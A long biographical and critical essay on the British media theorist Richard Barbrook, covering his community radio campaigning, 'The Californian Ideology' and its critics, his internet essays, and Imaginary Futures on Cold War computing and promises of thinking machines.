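# Richard Barbrook: career, writings and political work

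## Education, community radio and media policy, to 1995

Richard Barbrook (born 1956) is a British political scientist who taught for many years at the University of Westminster in London. He is known mainly for "The Californian Ideology" (1995), an essay written with Andy Cameron that criticises the free-market politics of Silicon Valley, and for *Imaginary Futures* (2007), a book about how promises of thinking machines have been used politically. Before writing about these subjects, he spent much of the 1980s as a radio activist and writer on radio policy.

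Barbrook was born in Nottingham and grew up mostly in Loughborough and Canterbury. He took a first degree in social and political science at Downing College, Cambridge, in the late 1970s, then an MA at Essex and a doctorate at Kent. Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of art and media, lists the three universities without dates or a thesis title. Several other sites carry slightly altered versions of the same few sentences. He probably wrote them himself, so any detail that rests on them alone is probably his own account.

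Barbrook recalled in Times Higher Education's *Interview with Richard Barbrook* (2018) that Cambridge gave him "a very strong dose of class hatred". At school he had read the historian Lewis Namier on the Whig oligarchy of the eighteenth century, and at university he thought he had met the same oligarchy, still reproducing itself. He also went every week to the lectures of Walter Ullmann, a historian of the papacy and medieval political thought, and later decided that Ullmann was the first "Hegelian Marxist" to teach him. The other influence he names is punk, which he understood as refusing deference and making things oneself, and which he put into practice in radio.

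According to George Eaton's profile *Richard Barbrook, the man war-gaming a Corbyn government* (2018), Barbrook joined the Labour Party in 1980 and sided with the followers of Tony Benn, the leader of the party's left. He met John McDonnell, then a London councillor, through Labour politics, and the two collaborated much later.

### Pirates, community stations and Spectrum Radio

Legal radio in Britain at the time came from the BBC, which was funded by a licence fee, and the Independent Broadcasting Authority (IBA), which licensed commercial local stations and ran their transmitters. Barbrook calls this a "duopoly" in *Melodies or rhythms?*, his article for the radio issue of *Popular Music* (1990). He adds that the state owned the spectrum and that Britain, unlike most industrial countries, left unused some of the frequencies international treaties had given it. The shortage of stations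 was therefore partly a choice, which the usual talk of crowded airwaves tended to obscure.

Pirate stations, which broadcast without a licence, moved into the gap. According to an article on British radio in *RTV Theory and Practice* (1988), which repeatedly cites Barbrook's studies, they could afford to because microelectronics had made transmitters cheap and easy to use. Kiss FM, a London pirate, used them to play house music, which producers made cheaply with similar equipment. The Community Radio Association lobbied for non-commercial stations run by co-operatives or voluntary groups. Many of its members disliked the pirates' law-breaking or saw the music stations as rivals, but others ran pirate stations themselves.

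Both groups faced opposition. According to *RTV Theory and Practice*, the commercial stations' trade association complained that pirates paid no royalties or transmitter rent and took away listeners whom advertisers were paying to reach. Part of the left was also hostile, arguing that the pirates undermined the BBC and the IBA.

In 1986 the Home Office, the ministry then in charge of broadcasting, announced an experiment with a small number of low-powered community stations, but cancelled it four days before the licences were due. In a 1987 study that the article cites, Barbrook attributed the cancellation to politics, as a leak suggested that the chairman of the Conservative Party had vetoed the plan for fear of programmes by leftists and ethnic minorities. He also read the experiment itself as an attempt to enlist community radio in policing the inner cities. These readings are in tension,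 but could both be true if ministers wanted tame stations and then doubted that they would get them. The policing idea gains some support from a 1988 remark by Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary, who praised community stations as a way to prevent crime by fostering a "sense of responsibility". *RTV Theory and Practice* quotes the remark with an exclamation mark.

The government tried again in February 1987 with a consultation paper, *Radio: Choices and Opportunities*, which Home Office (1987) papers describe as a plan for "new and less regulated radio services". Barbrook's essay on British radio in the 1990s, "Choice or Participation?", looks like a reply. By participation he meant getting on the air and having a say in how the station was run, which listeners would not gain just by having more stations to choose from. He argued in 1987 that once equipment no longer required much money or training,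 a station could do without its technical hierarchy and govern itself as a co-operative. This argument tied the radio campaign to wider demands for democracy at work and airtime for social movements. Another of his essays, "F.M. Fatale", deals with London's pirate stations.

Barbrook also worked on the economics of community radio. One campaigner put the start-up cost of an average station at about £45,000, and in 1986 Barbrook and a co-author named Davis calculated that a sector of around 1,000 stations could turn over £169 million a year. Labour promised to support an expansion of this kind at the 1987 election, which it lost. In France, the Socialist government had already licensed the left-wing *radios libres* ("free radios"), but Barbrook found in a 1988 study that commercial interests still took over the airwaves. This was a warning to campaigners that legal recognition alone would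 not keep a station in its listeners' hands.

Britain's Broadcasting Act of 1990 responded to the demand that the pirates had uncovered by encouraging private companies to open stations funded by advertising. According to Eurozine's *Mutualism, massive and the city to come*, the result was a large number of stations that sounded alike. Peter Lewis, a campaigner and academic, estimates in *Scenes from a Community Radio Campaign, 1972–2009* (2010) that community radio took more than three decades to win recognition. In *Discursive absence* (2015), he repeats a complaint he first made in 1989, that academics hardly wrote about radio and that people who worked in it therefore lacked a language for criticising policy. Barbrook's essays are valuable partly because there was so little other scholarship on the subject.

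His own venture was Spectrum Radio, a multilingual station for London. He told Eaton it was meant to "enable refugee and immigrant groups to make programmes for their own communities", and so bypass the mainstream media. His ally was the Greater London Council (GLC), the capital's elected authority, which Labour controlled from 1981 and where McDonnell ran finance. Eaton does not say whether the council gave money, premises or only political backing.

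Biographies on HuffPost and on the site of Class Wargames, a group Barbrook later founded, date his work on Spectrum to the early 1980s. However, *Request to change Format*, by the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, gives the station's launch date as June 1990. Radio World's *Spectrum Brings World to London* also reports that the station first received a licence that year, for a single medium-wave frequency. Thatcher's government had already abolished the GLC in 1986.

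Most likely, a group of campaigners formed while the GLC still existed and waited several years for permission to broadcast. Careless shortening may have added to the confusion. In the Monoskop version, "the early-1980s" appears in a sentence about pirate and community radio in general, and the next sentence mentions Spectrum without a date. HuffPost's shorter text merges the two sentences.

Sources also differ on Barbrook's role in creating the station. Eaton writes that he "founded" it, while according to the biographies he helped set it up. The second account is safer, since it is apparently his own and he would have little reason to understate his part. The licensed station's programmes matched the original idea fairly well. Ofcom's *Spectrum Radio* describes a "unique remit" to serve ethnic communities, including Asian, Russian, Polish, Chinese, Arabic, Irish and African listeners, with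 programmes that reflected their languages and cultures.

### Minitel and the European research

Free radio also took Barbrook to Paris, where he came across Minitel, the online network of the French state telephone company. Subscribers looked things up and exchanged messages on a small terminal connected to the telephone line, years before the web existed. Barbrook described Minitel to Times Higher Education as "a sort of protointernet" and said that after seeing it he was just waiting for the real thing to arrive.

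The way people used Minitel impressed Barbrook. *The Revival of the Media Utopias* (1995), an extract from his first book that circulated on the nettime mailing list, cites Minitel and the early internet as proof that users could turn a simple e-mail system into a participatory medium. Both networks carried only text at first, but a user could write to one person or to many, and everyone who could receive could also send. This was a large change for Barbrook, who had spent years on the problem of who was allowed a transmitter. The market had not produced either network unaided. A state company ran Minitel, and Barbrook acknowledges that the internet still depended on the American defence budget and on universities.

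By the late 1980s Barbrook had a research post at Westminster, a polytechnic until 1992, where he studied media regulation in what is now the European Union until the early 1990s. According to Monoskop, "some" of this research was published in his book *Media Freedom*; according to Class Wargames, "much" of it was. The book relies a good deal on French experience, which may be due as much to those trips to Paris as to his work at the institute.

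### *Media Freedom*

Pluto Press published Barbrook's *Media Freedom* in May 1995. In it, he asks why nearly everyone in a democracy supports a free media when many of the same people believe that the media have turned politics into a branch of show business. He answers that the meaning of "media freedom" has changed. For the revolutionaries of the late eighteenth century, it meant that citizens published their own opinions. Benjamin Franklin and Jean-Paul Marat, for example, could write, print and sell their own papers because a hand-operated wooden press was cheap to buy or hire. The political right of free speech depended on the economic right to own a press, so it excluded women and men without property, and Barbrook does not treat the period as a lost golden age.

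Industrial printing ended this arrangement, which Barbrook attributes to costs. Most of the expense of a newspaper goes into the first copy, the work of its journalists and printers, and every further copy is cheap. Long print runs lowered the price until almost anyone could buy a paper. They also required machinery that no single citizen could afford, so companies and banks took over, and journalists became employees who wrote what their employers would accept. Radio changed in the same way, but much faster. In its first years, its users were amateur engineers who both sent and received. Then manufacturers began to mass-produce sets that could only receive.

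The rest of the book traces attempts to repair the damage. Radicals in the French Revolution's Jacobin tradition wanted the state to own the presses on the people's behalf. Lenin put this into practice, and the ruling party sent out propaganda that people could not answer. The French Socialist leader Léon Blum supported a democratic version, in which citizens would influence state broadcasting through the parties they voted for. After 1945, several countries even shared out broadcasting jobs, from top managers to doorkeepers, according to each party's share of the vote. The BBC kept the parties at a distance but was hardly more open. It kept trade union and Labour leaders off the air during the General Strike of 1926. Barbrook concludes that public broadcasting gave people a kind of representation but no way of speaking for themselves.

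The New Left of the 1960s and 1970s tried to restore that. Its activists drew on the Situationists, a mainly French group of radical artists and theorists who argued that modern society had reduced people to spectators. They set up newspapers and radio stations to be run by their own staff and audiences. Italy became the main example. After a court ruled there in 1975 that seizing a pirate station's transmitter was unconstitutional, thousands of unlicensed stations appeared, most of them commercial. The philosopher Félix Guattari hoped that the radical minority would link up into an "electronic agora", a permanent public meeting on the air, named after the assembly place of ancient Athens.

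Barbrook favours this model but is frank about its decline. The stations relied on unpaid work. When political enthusiasm faded in the late 1970s, the volunteers left, and by the late 1980s many of the surviving stations were run by small groups of militants who had little in common with their audience.

Meanwhile the right had taken up the promise of participation. Neoliberalism is the view that markets, with little state ownership or regulation, should organise most of economic life. It came to power in Britain with Margaret Thatcher. Barbrook said in Matthew Sheffield's podcast interview *Richard Barbrook on libertarianism, neoliberalism and "Californian Ideology"* that her government connected free-market economics with the new "sunrise industries". In broadcasting, neoliberalism depended on encryption. A station that sends its signal to everybody cannot charge each listener, so it relies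 on advertising or a licence fee. Encryption lets it lock out people who have not paid. Programmes could then be sold like other goods, and neoliberals concluded that regulation was obsolete. They predicted that individuals with cameras and computers would soon be selling their own programmes over cable networks.

According to Barbrook, this did not happen because most of the cost of a programme still lay in making the first copy. A company that could spread the cost of an expensive series over a world audience would undercut any local producer, and by the early 1990s a handful of American, European and Japanese corporations dominated the trade. Viewers had become "channel zappers". News programmes competing for ratings copied one another's successful techniques, and politicians learned to supply soundbites that suited them.

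He is equally critical of technological determinism, the belief that new technology alone decides how society changes. His main example is Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian professor of English who expected television and computers to dissolve old hatreds in a "global village". Barbrook replies that China had printing long before Gutenberg without social upheaval as a result, and that the press mattered so much in Europe because a money economy and a struggle for political rights were already under way. The argument is good, but it is in some tension with his own account, in which much depends on the price of a press or a transmitter. He avoids inconsistency by treating cheap equipment as a condition of participation, which people still have to want and organise.

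By the end of the 1980s, European Socialist parties offered a compromise in which private and public channels would coexist and regulators would make sure that rival opinions were heard. Barbrook grants that this would combine guaranteed access for the parties with more choice for the audience, but he thinks citizens would take part only very indirectly. He hopes that the self-managed media of the 1970s might return on a larger scale through computer networks. Media companies wanted encryption and enforceable copyright to build an international "electronic marketplace", and he thinks a global electronic agora is "waiting to be born as well". He has just described how community radio declined once its volunteers lost heart, and his only strong reason for expecting an online version to do better is that the internet of 1995 already ran on the voluntary collaboration of its users.

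## The Hypermedia Research Centre and the critique of Wired, 1995 to 2005

Barbrook had spent ten years expecting something like Minitel to reach Britain, but British Telecom, which the government privatised in 1984, preferred to sell fast lines to banks in the City of London. The British public took up the internet instead in the 1990s, and much of its software and the discussion about it came from California. In his introduction to Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook remembers the opening of Cyberia, a London internet café, in September 1994. He writes that he had been right to expect the English to enjoy going online, but wrong to expect the technology to come from France.

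In the same year Andy Cameron, a colleague at Westminster, recruited Barbrook to help set up an MA in Hypermedia Studies. Hypermedia was the 1990s word for linked, interactive digital media such as websites and CD-ROMs. Barbrook calls the degree the first in Europe to focus on the internet. The two men founded the university's Hypermedia Research Centre in 1995. According to Monoskop, Barbrook coordinated the centre and led the MA until 2005.

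Cameron (1959–2012) taught photography and had once belonged to a Trotskyist group. In 1995 he and some of his students founded Antirom, an art collective that experimented with interactive CD-ROMs. Several of its members became well-known designers. In 2001 he moved to Fabrica, the research centre that the clothing company Benetton runs in Italy, where he stayed for eight years and became executive director. He later worked for an advertising agency in London.

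The MA combined software skills with social theory. In *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), an interview with Nathan Schneider for the *International Journal of Communication*, Barbrook says former students have told him that the programs he taught them are obsolete but that they still use terms like "post-Fordism" and "gift economy" when pitching for jobs. (Post-Fordism is the idea that flexible, often short-term work has replaced the assembly line as the model for the economy.) The centre also created projects, including J's Joint, an experimental online social space. In 1997 Barbrook helped found Cybersalon, a London forum for debating digital culture, and he later became one of its directors.

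### How "The Californian Ideology" came about

One evening in the spring of 1995, Cameron handed Barbrook an issue of *Wired*, the San Francisco magazine for internet enthusiasts. Cameron said he was tired of English people who would never support privatising the National Health Service but accepted every free-market idea *Wired* published about the internet. He suggested that they write an attack on the magazine that could also serve as a manifesto for the new centre.

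They drafted passages separately, then revised each other's work. Barbrook says plenty of beer and weed helped. He remembers the writing taking a few weeks, but the notes cite magazines from August 1995, so they must have kept adding to the essay over the summer. They took the title from *The German Ideology*, in which Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels attacked their former friends among the philosophers of Berlin.

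The MA also needed students. Barbrook told Schneider that the two were "trying rather shamelessly to recruit", and he gives this as the reason for the rousing passages about digital craftsmen at the end.

Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* first appeared in 1995 in *Mute*, a London magazine of art and politics that friends of theirs produced. On 14 December Geert Lovink, a Dutch media critic, sent the essay to Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture with a largely European outlook, where it "took off like a rocket", in Barbrook's words. The journal *Science as Culture* published a revised version in 1996. Barbrook says they sent it there because academics have to publish in academic journals.

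### The argument

*The Californian Ideology* begins its history on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to remove hippie protesters from People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. On that day, business conservatives and the counterculture seemed to want incompatible futures. In the essay, Barbrook and Cameron set out to explain how the two sides had come to share an ideology less than thirty years later.

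"The Californian Ideology" traces these ideas largely to Marshall McLuhan. West Coast radicals took from him the hope that computers and telephones would create an "electronic agora", the public meeting place Barbrook had discussed in *Media Freedom*. Conservatives took from him the hope of an "electronic marketplace", in which competition would do away with monopolies and regulators. Both groups were technological determinists, so neither thought it had to fight for its future. Both also disliked the state, the left because it funded the military and the right because it interfered with markets. Someone could therefore hold both hopes at once.

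In the essay, Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, represents the left-wing hope and *Wired* the right-wing one. The magazine reported enthusiastically on the technological ideas of Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, but in Barbrook and Cameron's view ignored his plans to cut welfare.

Barbrook and Cameron explain the Californian Ideology's appeal to skilled workers through the "virtual class", a term they borrow from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein for programmers, engineers, game developers and other communications specialists. Employers could not put such people on an assembly line or replace them with machines, so they hired them on fixed-term contracts. The workers were well paid and could largely decide when and where to work, but they had no job security. They had inherited the hippies' dislike of bosses but depended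 on the market for their living, and the Californian Ideology allowed them to see the market itself as a kind of freedom.

This is the most original part of the essay because it explains beliefs through the working lives of the people who held them. It is also thinly documented. The main evidence on contract work is one book about Silicon Valley, Dennis Hayes's *Behind the Silicon Curtain*. The revised version also cites Douglas Coupland's novel *Microserfs*.

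The historical case is better supported. Barbrook and Cameron argue that public money and unpaid enthusiasts did much of what *Wired* credited to entrepreneurs:

- The American government, through the military and the universities, paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first twenty years.
- IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the Defense Department during the Korean War.
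- Hobbyists who wanted cheap machines of their own invented the personal computer.
- California depended on public irrigation, roads and universities, and its technology firms lived off military contracts.

The authors remark that Americans had always had state planning, "only they call it the defence budget". Their earliest example, Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, is weaker. They call it the first computer and cite the British government's £17,470 grant for it, but it was a calculating machine that Babbage never finished.

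Barbrook and Cameron also criticised the "Jeffersonian democracy" that *Wired* and its allies promised online, a society of independent individuals free of overbearing government. Thomas Jefferson had wanted every American to have at least fifty acres so as to depend on nobody, but he owned nearly 200 people. His house had a "dumb waiter" that brought food up from the kitchen, and Barbrook and Cameron suggested that it spared him the sight of the slaves on whom he relied. They thought the virtual class was in a similar position, living in guarded suburbs while poorly paid workers, most of them not white, assembled its chips and looked after its children. They also feared a lasting divide between the "information rich" and the "information poor", as telephone companies were already neglecting poor districts.

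The same passage contains Barbrook's first published thoughts on artificial intelligence. He and Cameron interpret the wish for thinking machines as a wish for slaves who would never rebel. They object that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines.

Barbrook and Cameron proposed a European alternative to the Californian approach, which Martin Bangemann, a European commissioner, had recommended in a 1994 report for the European Union. They used Minitel as a counterexample. The French state telephone company had given a free terminal to anyone who would do without a paper directory, and once enough people were connected, businesses and community groups had a reason to offer services. Barbrook and Cameron wanted governments to ensure, in the same way, that every citizen could get a fibre-optic connection at the lowest possible price. Private companies and volunteers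 would share the network, and "digital artisans", skilled workers with control over their own craft, would design what ran on it. They also wanted to keep much of what California had to offer, including its feminism, its gay liberation and some of its entrepreneurs' energy.

In the 1995 text, Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the digital future "can be" a hybrid of state, business and amateur effort. The version reprinted in 2015 has "will be" instead. This change brought them closer to treating the future as settled, which they had attacked others for doing.

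### Objections and replies

Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied in *Mute* in 1996 with "19th Century Nostrums Are Not Solutions to 21st Century Problems". He accused Barbrook and Cameron of "profound ignorance of economics" and complained that they had not even vaguely defined their European solution. He argued that European governments had for years put taxpayers' money into huge technology projects with firms like Siemens and Philips, and that almost all of these projects had been disasters. He also argued that high taxes had left Europeans with less to spend on technology.

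The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair. "The Californian Ideology" makes a definite proposal, a fibre-optic line to every home, but does not work out what it would cost or who would run it. Rossetto had the stronger argument about Europe's record, because Minitel is only one success and he was talking about such projects in general. Nor does the fact that public money created the internet show that public management would have served people better once commercial use began. Barbrook has since conceded some of this. He writes in *The Internet Revolution* that no denunciation could defeat the magazine's most convincing argument, which was that the internet was being built on the West Coast. He also told Schneider that it would have been really difficult to get Europe's national telephone monopolies to build a common Minitel.

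Rossetto responded to concerns about the information poor by calling them "have-laters", people who would get the technology eventually. Barbrook later quoted this as a typical promise of a liberation that never arrives. But Rossetto's forecast about access was largely accurate in rich countries. By 2015 Barbrook was comparing the internet to water and power, and described students who could not imagine life without it. His and Cameron's wider concern about who would own the network and profit from it remains even when everyone is connected.

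Other critics accepted the main thesis but disputed its reach. David Hudson, who edited an online journal called *Rewired*, thought Barbrook and Cameron had mistaken *Wired* for the voice of a whole industry that held many different views. His interview with Rossetto, *What Kind of Libertarian?* (1996), went out on Nettime that December in the hope of provoking "a few considered responses". Gary Kamiya of the online magazine *Salon* found it "ludicrous" to present high-tech libertarianism as a revival of racism. He had a point about the claim that white Californians' fear of revolt after the Los Angeles riots fed the search for mechanical servants, since Barbrook and Cameron offer no evidence that any researcher thought this way. Their argument about telephone companies and poor neighbourhoods does not depend on that claim.

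When Schneider asked about the charge of anti-Americanism, Barbrook said he and Cameron were worried that people on Nettime had been "praising us for being anti-American". They had taken care to praise California's do-it-yourself culture, but readers had skipped those parts, which is unsurprising given that the essay also compares the internet to a slave plantation. Schneider suggested that the polemic was a large part of the essay's power, and Barbrook agreed.

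Schneider also asked what evidence they had beyond *Wired*. Barbrook said they had been far too busy in 1995 to do research in the Bay Area, because they had to get the MA approved, write its syllabus and raise money for it. They used the books and magazines on their shelves and whatever they could find online. He knew the area a little, having spent the summer of 1981 there while working on his doctorate.

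Later research showed that the lack of fieldwork mattered. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* traced the editors of *Wired* back to the commune movement of the 1960s. In Barbrook's summary, this group "was never on the left", despite its hippie rhetoric, and its bible, the *Whole Earth Catalog*, did not mention the war in Vietnam. Barbrook is generous about the book and says that he and Cameron had told the story in broad terms, but he told Schneider that he did not think they had got anything wrong. That is too kind to the essay. If the people behind *Wired* came from a part of the counterculture that had always avoided left-wing politics, then their politics changed much less than the story of People's Park implies, and the union of enemies was less strange. The essay's account of why contract workers liked the result could still be true.

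The sociologist Thomas Streeter was more supportive. In his chapter *That Deep Romantic Chasm* (1999), he follows the careers of two pioneers of computer culture, Stewart Brand and Theodor Nelson, to find out why faith in markets had come to seem thrilling. He presents the chapter as confirming and elaborating Barbrook and Cameron's argument.

### Four essays on the internet

In February 1996 the United States passed a Telecommunications Act that lifted most limits on owning several kinds of media at once and made it an offence to let children see indecent material online. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, responded with a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which told governments that they had no authority there. In *Hypermedia Freedom*, Barbrook (1996) countered that cyberspace can never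 be separate from the societies and states in which people live, since the workers who lay its cables and write its programs have bodies, employers and governments.

He also correctly noted that Congress had freed the market and imposed censorship in the same law, which was awkward for anyone who believed that free markets and free speech went together. But the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997 under the First Amendment, a legacy of the Founding Fathers, whose cult he was mocking.

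Some readers thought Barbrook was as nostalgic as Barlow. One wrote in *Re: Never Mind the Cyberbollocks* (1996), on the online forum of the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, that if Barlow stood for the flower-carrying hippies of California, Barbrook belonged with the stone-throwers of Paris in May 1968.

"The Hi-Tech Gift Economy" (1998) points out that most people online were neither buying nor selling, which both *Wired* and its critics tended to overlook. They sent messages, answered strangers' questions and gave away software because they got far more back than they put in. Barbrook called this the hi-tech gift economy, and claimed that it could coexist with the market in a mixed economy rather than having to destroy it.

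Barbrook went further in "Cyber-Communism" (1999). Lance Strate of Fordham University had asked him for a provocative talk at a conference on McLuhan in 1998. Most people then saw the internet as the triumph of capitalism, so Barbrook decided to argue the opposite. He opened by announcing that the American military had paid for "the only working model of communism in human history: the Internet!"

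The first half of the written version is a satire. He compares the "digerati", the celebrated entrepreneurs and thinkers of the internet, to Lenin's vanguard party, since both asked the majority to put up with an elite now in return for freedom later. A table pairs *Pravda* with *Wired*, Moscow with Silicon Valley and Stalin's purges with corporate downsizing.

The second half uses the old Marxist idea that new ways of producing things eventually outgrow the form of ownership under which they developed. Copying costs almost nothing on the internet, and people in rich countries have spare time and money, so they share information online instead of selling it. Barbrook concluded that Americans were already practising communism whenever they went online, whatever they thought of it. He called this "cyber-communism", after the "cybernetic communism" of Soviet-era reformers who had hoped to plan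 an economy through computer networks.

In 2015 Barbrook described the essay as a "McLuhanist satire" that seemed "both prescient and dated", but also cited the gift economy as proof that people can organise collective work without money. That modest claim has stood up well, since volunteers do produce valuable software, but the essay's prediction that widespread copying would end commodity production has not come true. Barbrook now writes of the internet's "colonisation" by giant companies. Many of them depend on what their users post for free, so a gift economy can be profitable for whoever owns the platform.

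In *The Regulation of Liberty* (2000), Barbrook took a more sober view of commerce, arguing that online trade needs effective law because markets everywhere need courts and police to enforce their rules. "Theft remains theft even when committed with the latest technology", he wrote, a year after celebrating the mass disregard of copyright. In the essay's motto, Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommends laws that follow a people's customs. This may indicate how Barbrook reconciled the two positions, since file sharing had become a custom by 2000.

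The boom Barbrook was writing about also reached his own department. Companies lured students away from the MA with what he calls "ludicrously large salaries", and he says Benetton did the same with Cameron. He considers the critique he and Cameron wrote brilliant, but admits that it counted for little with people who were being offered three times their wages by the industry.

### The essay's later life

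The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam reissued "The Californian Ideology" in October 2015, together with "Cyber-Communism", as *The Internet Revolution*. Barbrook dedicated the book to Cameron, who had died three years before. In its description of the book, the publisher called the essay "vindicated" by the corporate takeover of the internet and by the revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The novelist Bruce Sterling reproduced this description on his blog at *Wired*, and it has since circulated as the magazine's own verdict, although *Wired* never recanted in those words.

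The essay had by then become a teaching text. Replying to the news on Nettime, Paolo Ruffino (2015) said he had lectured on it at the University of York that week. He had told his students to compare it with Apple's 1997 "Think Different" campaign, which sold computers as instruments of personal liberation. In a Nettime message from January 2022, quoted in Jon Lebkowsky's reply (2022), Sterling recommended a new article by the editor of *Wired* as very funny to anyone who remembered the list's old feud with the magazine, and called the 1995 essay "prescient". Lebkowsky replied that he found it boring.

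Academics have tried to update the argument. Uluorta and Quill (2022) extended it in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, published in a book about digital platforms. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) noted in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, which introduced a thematic issue of the *International Journal of Communication*, that the phrase had been a "buzzword" for critics of Silicon Valley for almost thirty years. Barbrook was at first annoyed when people used it without citing him and Cameron, but later decided that this was a sign of success.

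Barbrook also told Schneider that the thematic issue's contributors wrote about racism and sexism but avoided class. He criticised them for writing as if ideas made the world. He and Cameron had taken from Marx and Engels the view that ideas mostly follow from how people earn their living, which implies that the Californian Ideology will last as long as the economy that produced it. In 2023 he saw signs that neoliberalism was ending, because American magazines of both left and right were praising state planning, but he thought it was not over yet. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed that year, the American government stepped in, and investors who disliked taxes and regulation needed public money.

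## Imaginary Futures and his view of artificial intelligence, from 2004

While still running the Hypermedia Research Centre, Barbrook began to notice how old most predictions about computers were. In 1995 he and Cameron had mocked *Wired* for reviving a free-market vision of the internet from the early 1980s. Barbrook (2007) recalls in *Imaginary Futures* that a few years later he saw something similar on the left, where the open source programmers of the late 1990s had much the same dreams as the community media activists of the 1960s. He wanted to know why the promised future stayed the same while so much else changed.

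Barbrook gave his first answer in *New York Prophecies* (2004), an article for *Mute* about IBM's pavilion at the 1964 New York World's Fair. That August he presented the argument at ISEA, a symposium on electronic art. According to notes that Axel Bruns (2004) posted under the same title, Barbrook compared artificial intelligence to communism because both were always ten to twenty years away.

### The World's Fair

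The fair opened in Queens on 22 April 1964 and drew more than 51 million visitors over two years. NASA showed its rockets, General Motors offered a ride to a holiday resort on the moon, and General Electric staged a demonstration of nuclear fusion, which it said would make electricity too cheap to meter. Many companies brought a computer as a gimmick, such as the one in the Clairol pavilion that chose flattering hair colours for women.

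IBM devoted its whole pavilion to computing. Visitors sat on a 500-seat "People Wall", which lifted them into an egg-shaped theatre for a film and slide show by the designers Charles and Ray Eames. Its theme was that computers solve problems the same way the human mind does. On the ground floor, machines recognised handwriting and translated Russian into English.

Barbrook calls this sort of display an "imaginary future", a promised high-tech future used to justify present power and spending. He adapted the idea from the historian Eric Hobsbawm's "invented traditions", new customs that pass for ancient ones. In his abstract for ISEA, Barbrook says that both protect a passing social order by making it look like the product of another age. The British organisers of the Great Exhibition of 1851 tried an invented tradition, giving the best place in the Crystal Palace to Gothic Revival furniture,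 but the crowds preferred the steam engines. Other countries then held their own exhibitions to show that the future belonged to them.

In Barbrook's view, the 1964 fair differed from its predecessors because the exhibitors hid the military origins of their technology. At New York's previous fair, in 1939, General Motors had shown a model of an America of suburbs and motorways. It was propaganda for the car industry, but almost every visitor had been in a car, and by 1964 the forecast had largely come true. The rockets, reactors and mainframes of 1964 existed because of preparations for nuclear war. The exhibitors did not want to explain this to visiting families, so they talked about space tourism, free energy and thinking machines.

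Barbrook has better evidence about the weapons than about IBM's promises. He writes in the article that IBM "proudly announced" the coming of artificial intelligence, and follows this with a prediction that machines would probably match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, made that prediction in 1960, as a note in the later book shows. In an advertisement that Barbrook also quotes, IBM promises only that visitors will see computers use "your own everyday way of reasoning", which is far less than a conscious robot servant. At another of the pavilion's exhibits, a visitor handed in a card with a date on it and got back a news story from that day.

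### His father and the Cold War

Barbrook went to the fair when he was seven. The cover of *Imaginary Futures* has a photograph his father took there in June 1964, which shows Barbrook with his mother and sister in front of the Unisphere, the fair's giant steel globe. He found the photograph in a family album after starting his research. He clearly remembers only the rockets from that day.

The family was on its way to Boston, where his father, Alec Barbrook, an academic specialising in American politics, was to spend a year in the political science department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Barbrook writes that the American intelligence services funded the exchange. In Sheffield's podcast, he called it a "CIA scholarship" and claimed that the agency was paying for every professor and graduate student in the department.

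Barbrook told Schneider that his father, Alec, had met the sociologist Daniel Bell in the 1950s through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a CIA-funded organisation of anti-communist intellectuals. Bell and the economist Walt Rostow both came to dinner when they visited England. Rostow, who was Alec's "great hero", helped to direct the Vietnam War as President Johnson's national security adviser.

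The family details come from Barbrook himself. They help explain the book's tone, since its main villains are people he remembers from his parents' table. John Barker (2008), in *Up for Grabs*, a review first published in *Science as Culture*, thought Barbrook's hatred of their worldview gave the book "its drive and its edge".

### From military computing to "thinking" machines

Before finishing *Imaginary Futures*, Barbrook published *The Class of the New* (2006), a book about the forerunners of today's programmers and designers. He places such people between small proprietors and well-paid workers, and thinks the Californian Ideology exists to win them over to big business. *Imaginary Futures* came out in 2007, the year he moved to Westminster's politics department. The book expands the article on the World's Fair and adds a second imaginary future, the information society.

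He begins with military spending on early computers. ENIAC, the first computer to become famous in America, calculated artillery tables and the explosive power of nuclear bombs. IBM named its 701 model of 1952 the Defense Calculator, and only the armed forces and their suppliers bought it. From 1953 the company built the machines for SAGE, an air defence network that tracked Russian aircraft, and so developed graphic displays and networked terminals at the taxpayer's expense. A manufacturer of fighter planes placed the first order for the System/360, the range of computers that IBM launched just before the fair.

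This part of the case is solid, but it does not show that anyone invented the idea of thinking machines as a disguise. By Barbrook's own account, the mathematician Alan Turing was already arguing in Britain in the late 1940s that computers would think, and he had no weapons to promote. Barbrook claims, more carefully, that the idea later gave military-funded researchers a "cover story". But he often writes as if he had shown both that the story was useful and that people told it for that reason, and the second is harder to show.

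He then turns to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founder, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, had worked during the war on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving planes. Its central idea was feedback, in which a gunner or a machine acts, receives information about the result and corrects the next action. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) became an unexpected best-seller. Wiener also called on scientists to refuse military work, and he came to see the attempt to build artificial intelligence as a diversion from social justice and peace.

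By contrast, John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and for a time a close friend of Wiener's, helped to develop the atomic bomb and wanted America to attack Russia before the Russians could build their own. He took the idea that neurons work like switches from the researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and concluded that a computer with enough switches would begin to think. According to Barbrook, the military and the universities preferred his version of cybernetics. The field narrowed from a general theory of feedback to a programme for building electronic brains, and its new leaders left Wiener out of its history.

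Barker calls the recovery of Wiener "the big rescue job" of the book, but notices that Barbrook treats the two sides unequally. Barbrook traces von Neumann's politics to the nationalisation of his family's bank in Hungary in 1919, but offers no such history for the people he admires. The argument also relies too heavily on the contrast between Wiener and von Neumann. A researcher with no interest in the Cold War might have followed von Neumann simply because neurons and switches offered something to build.

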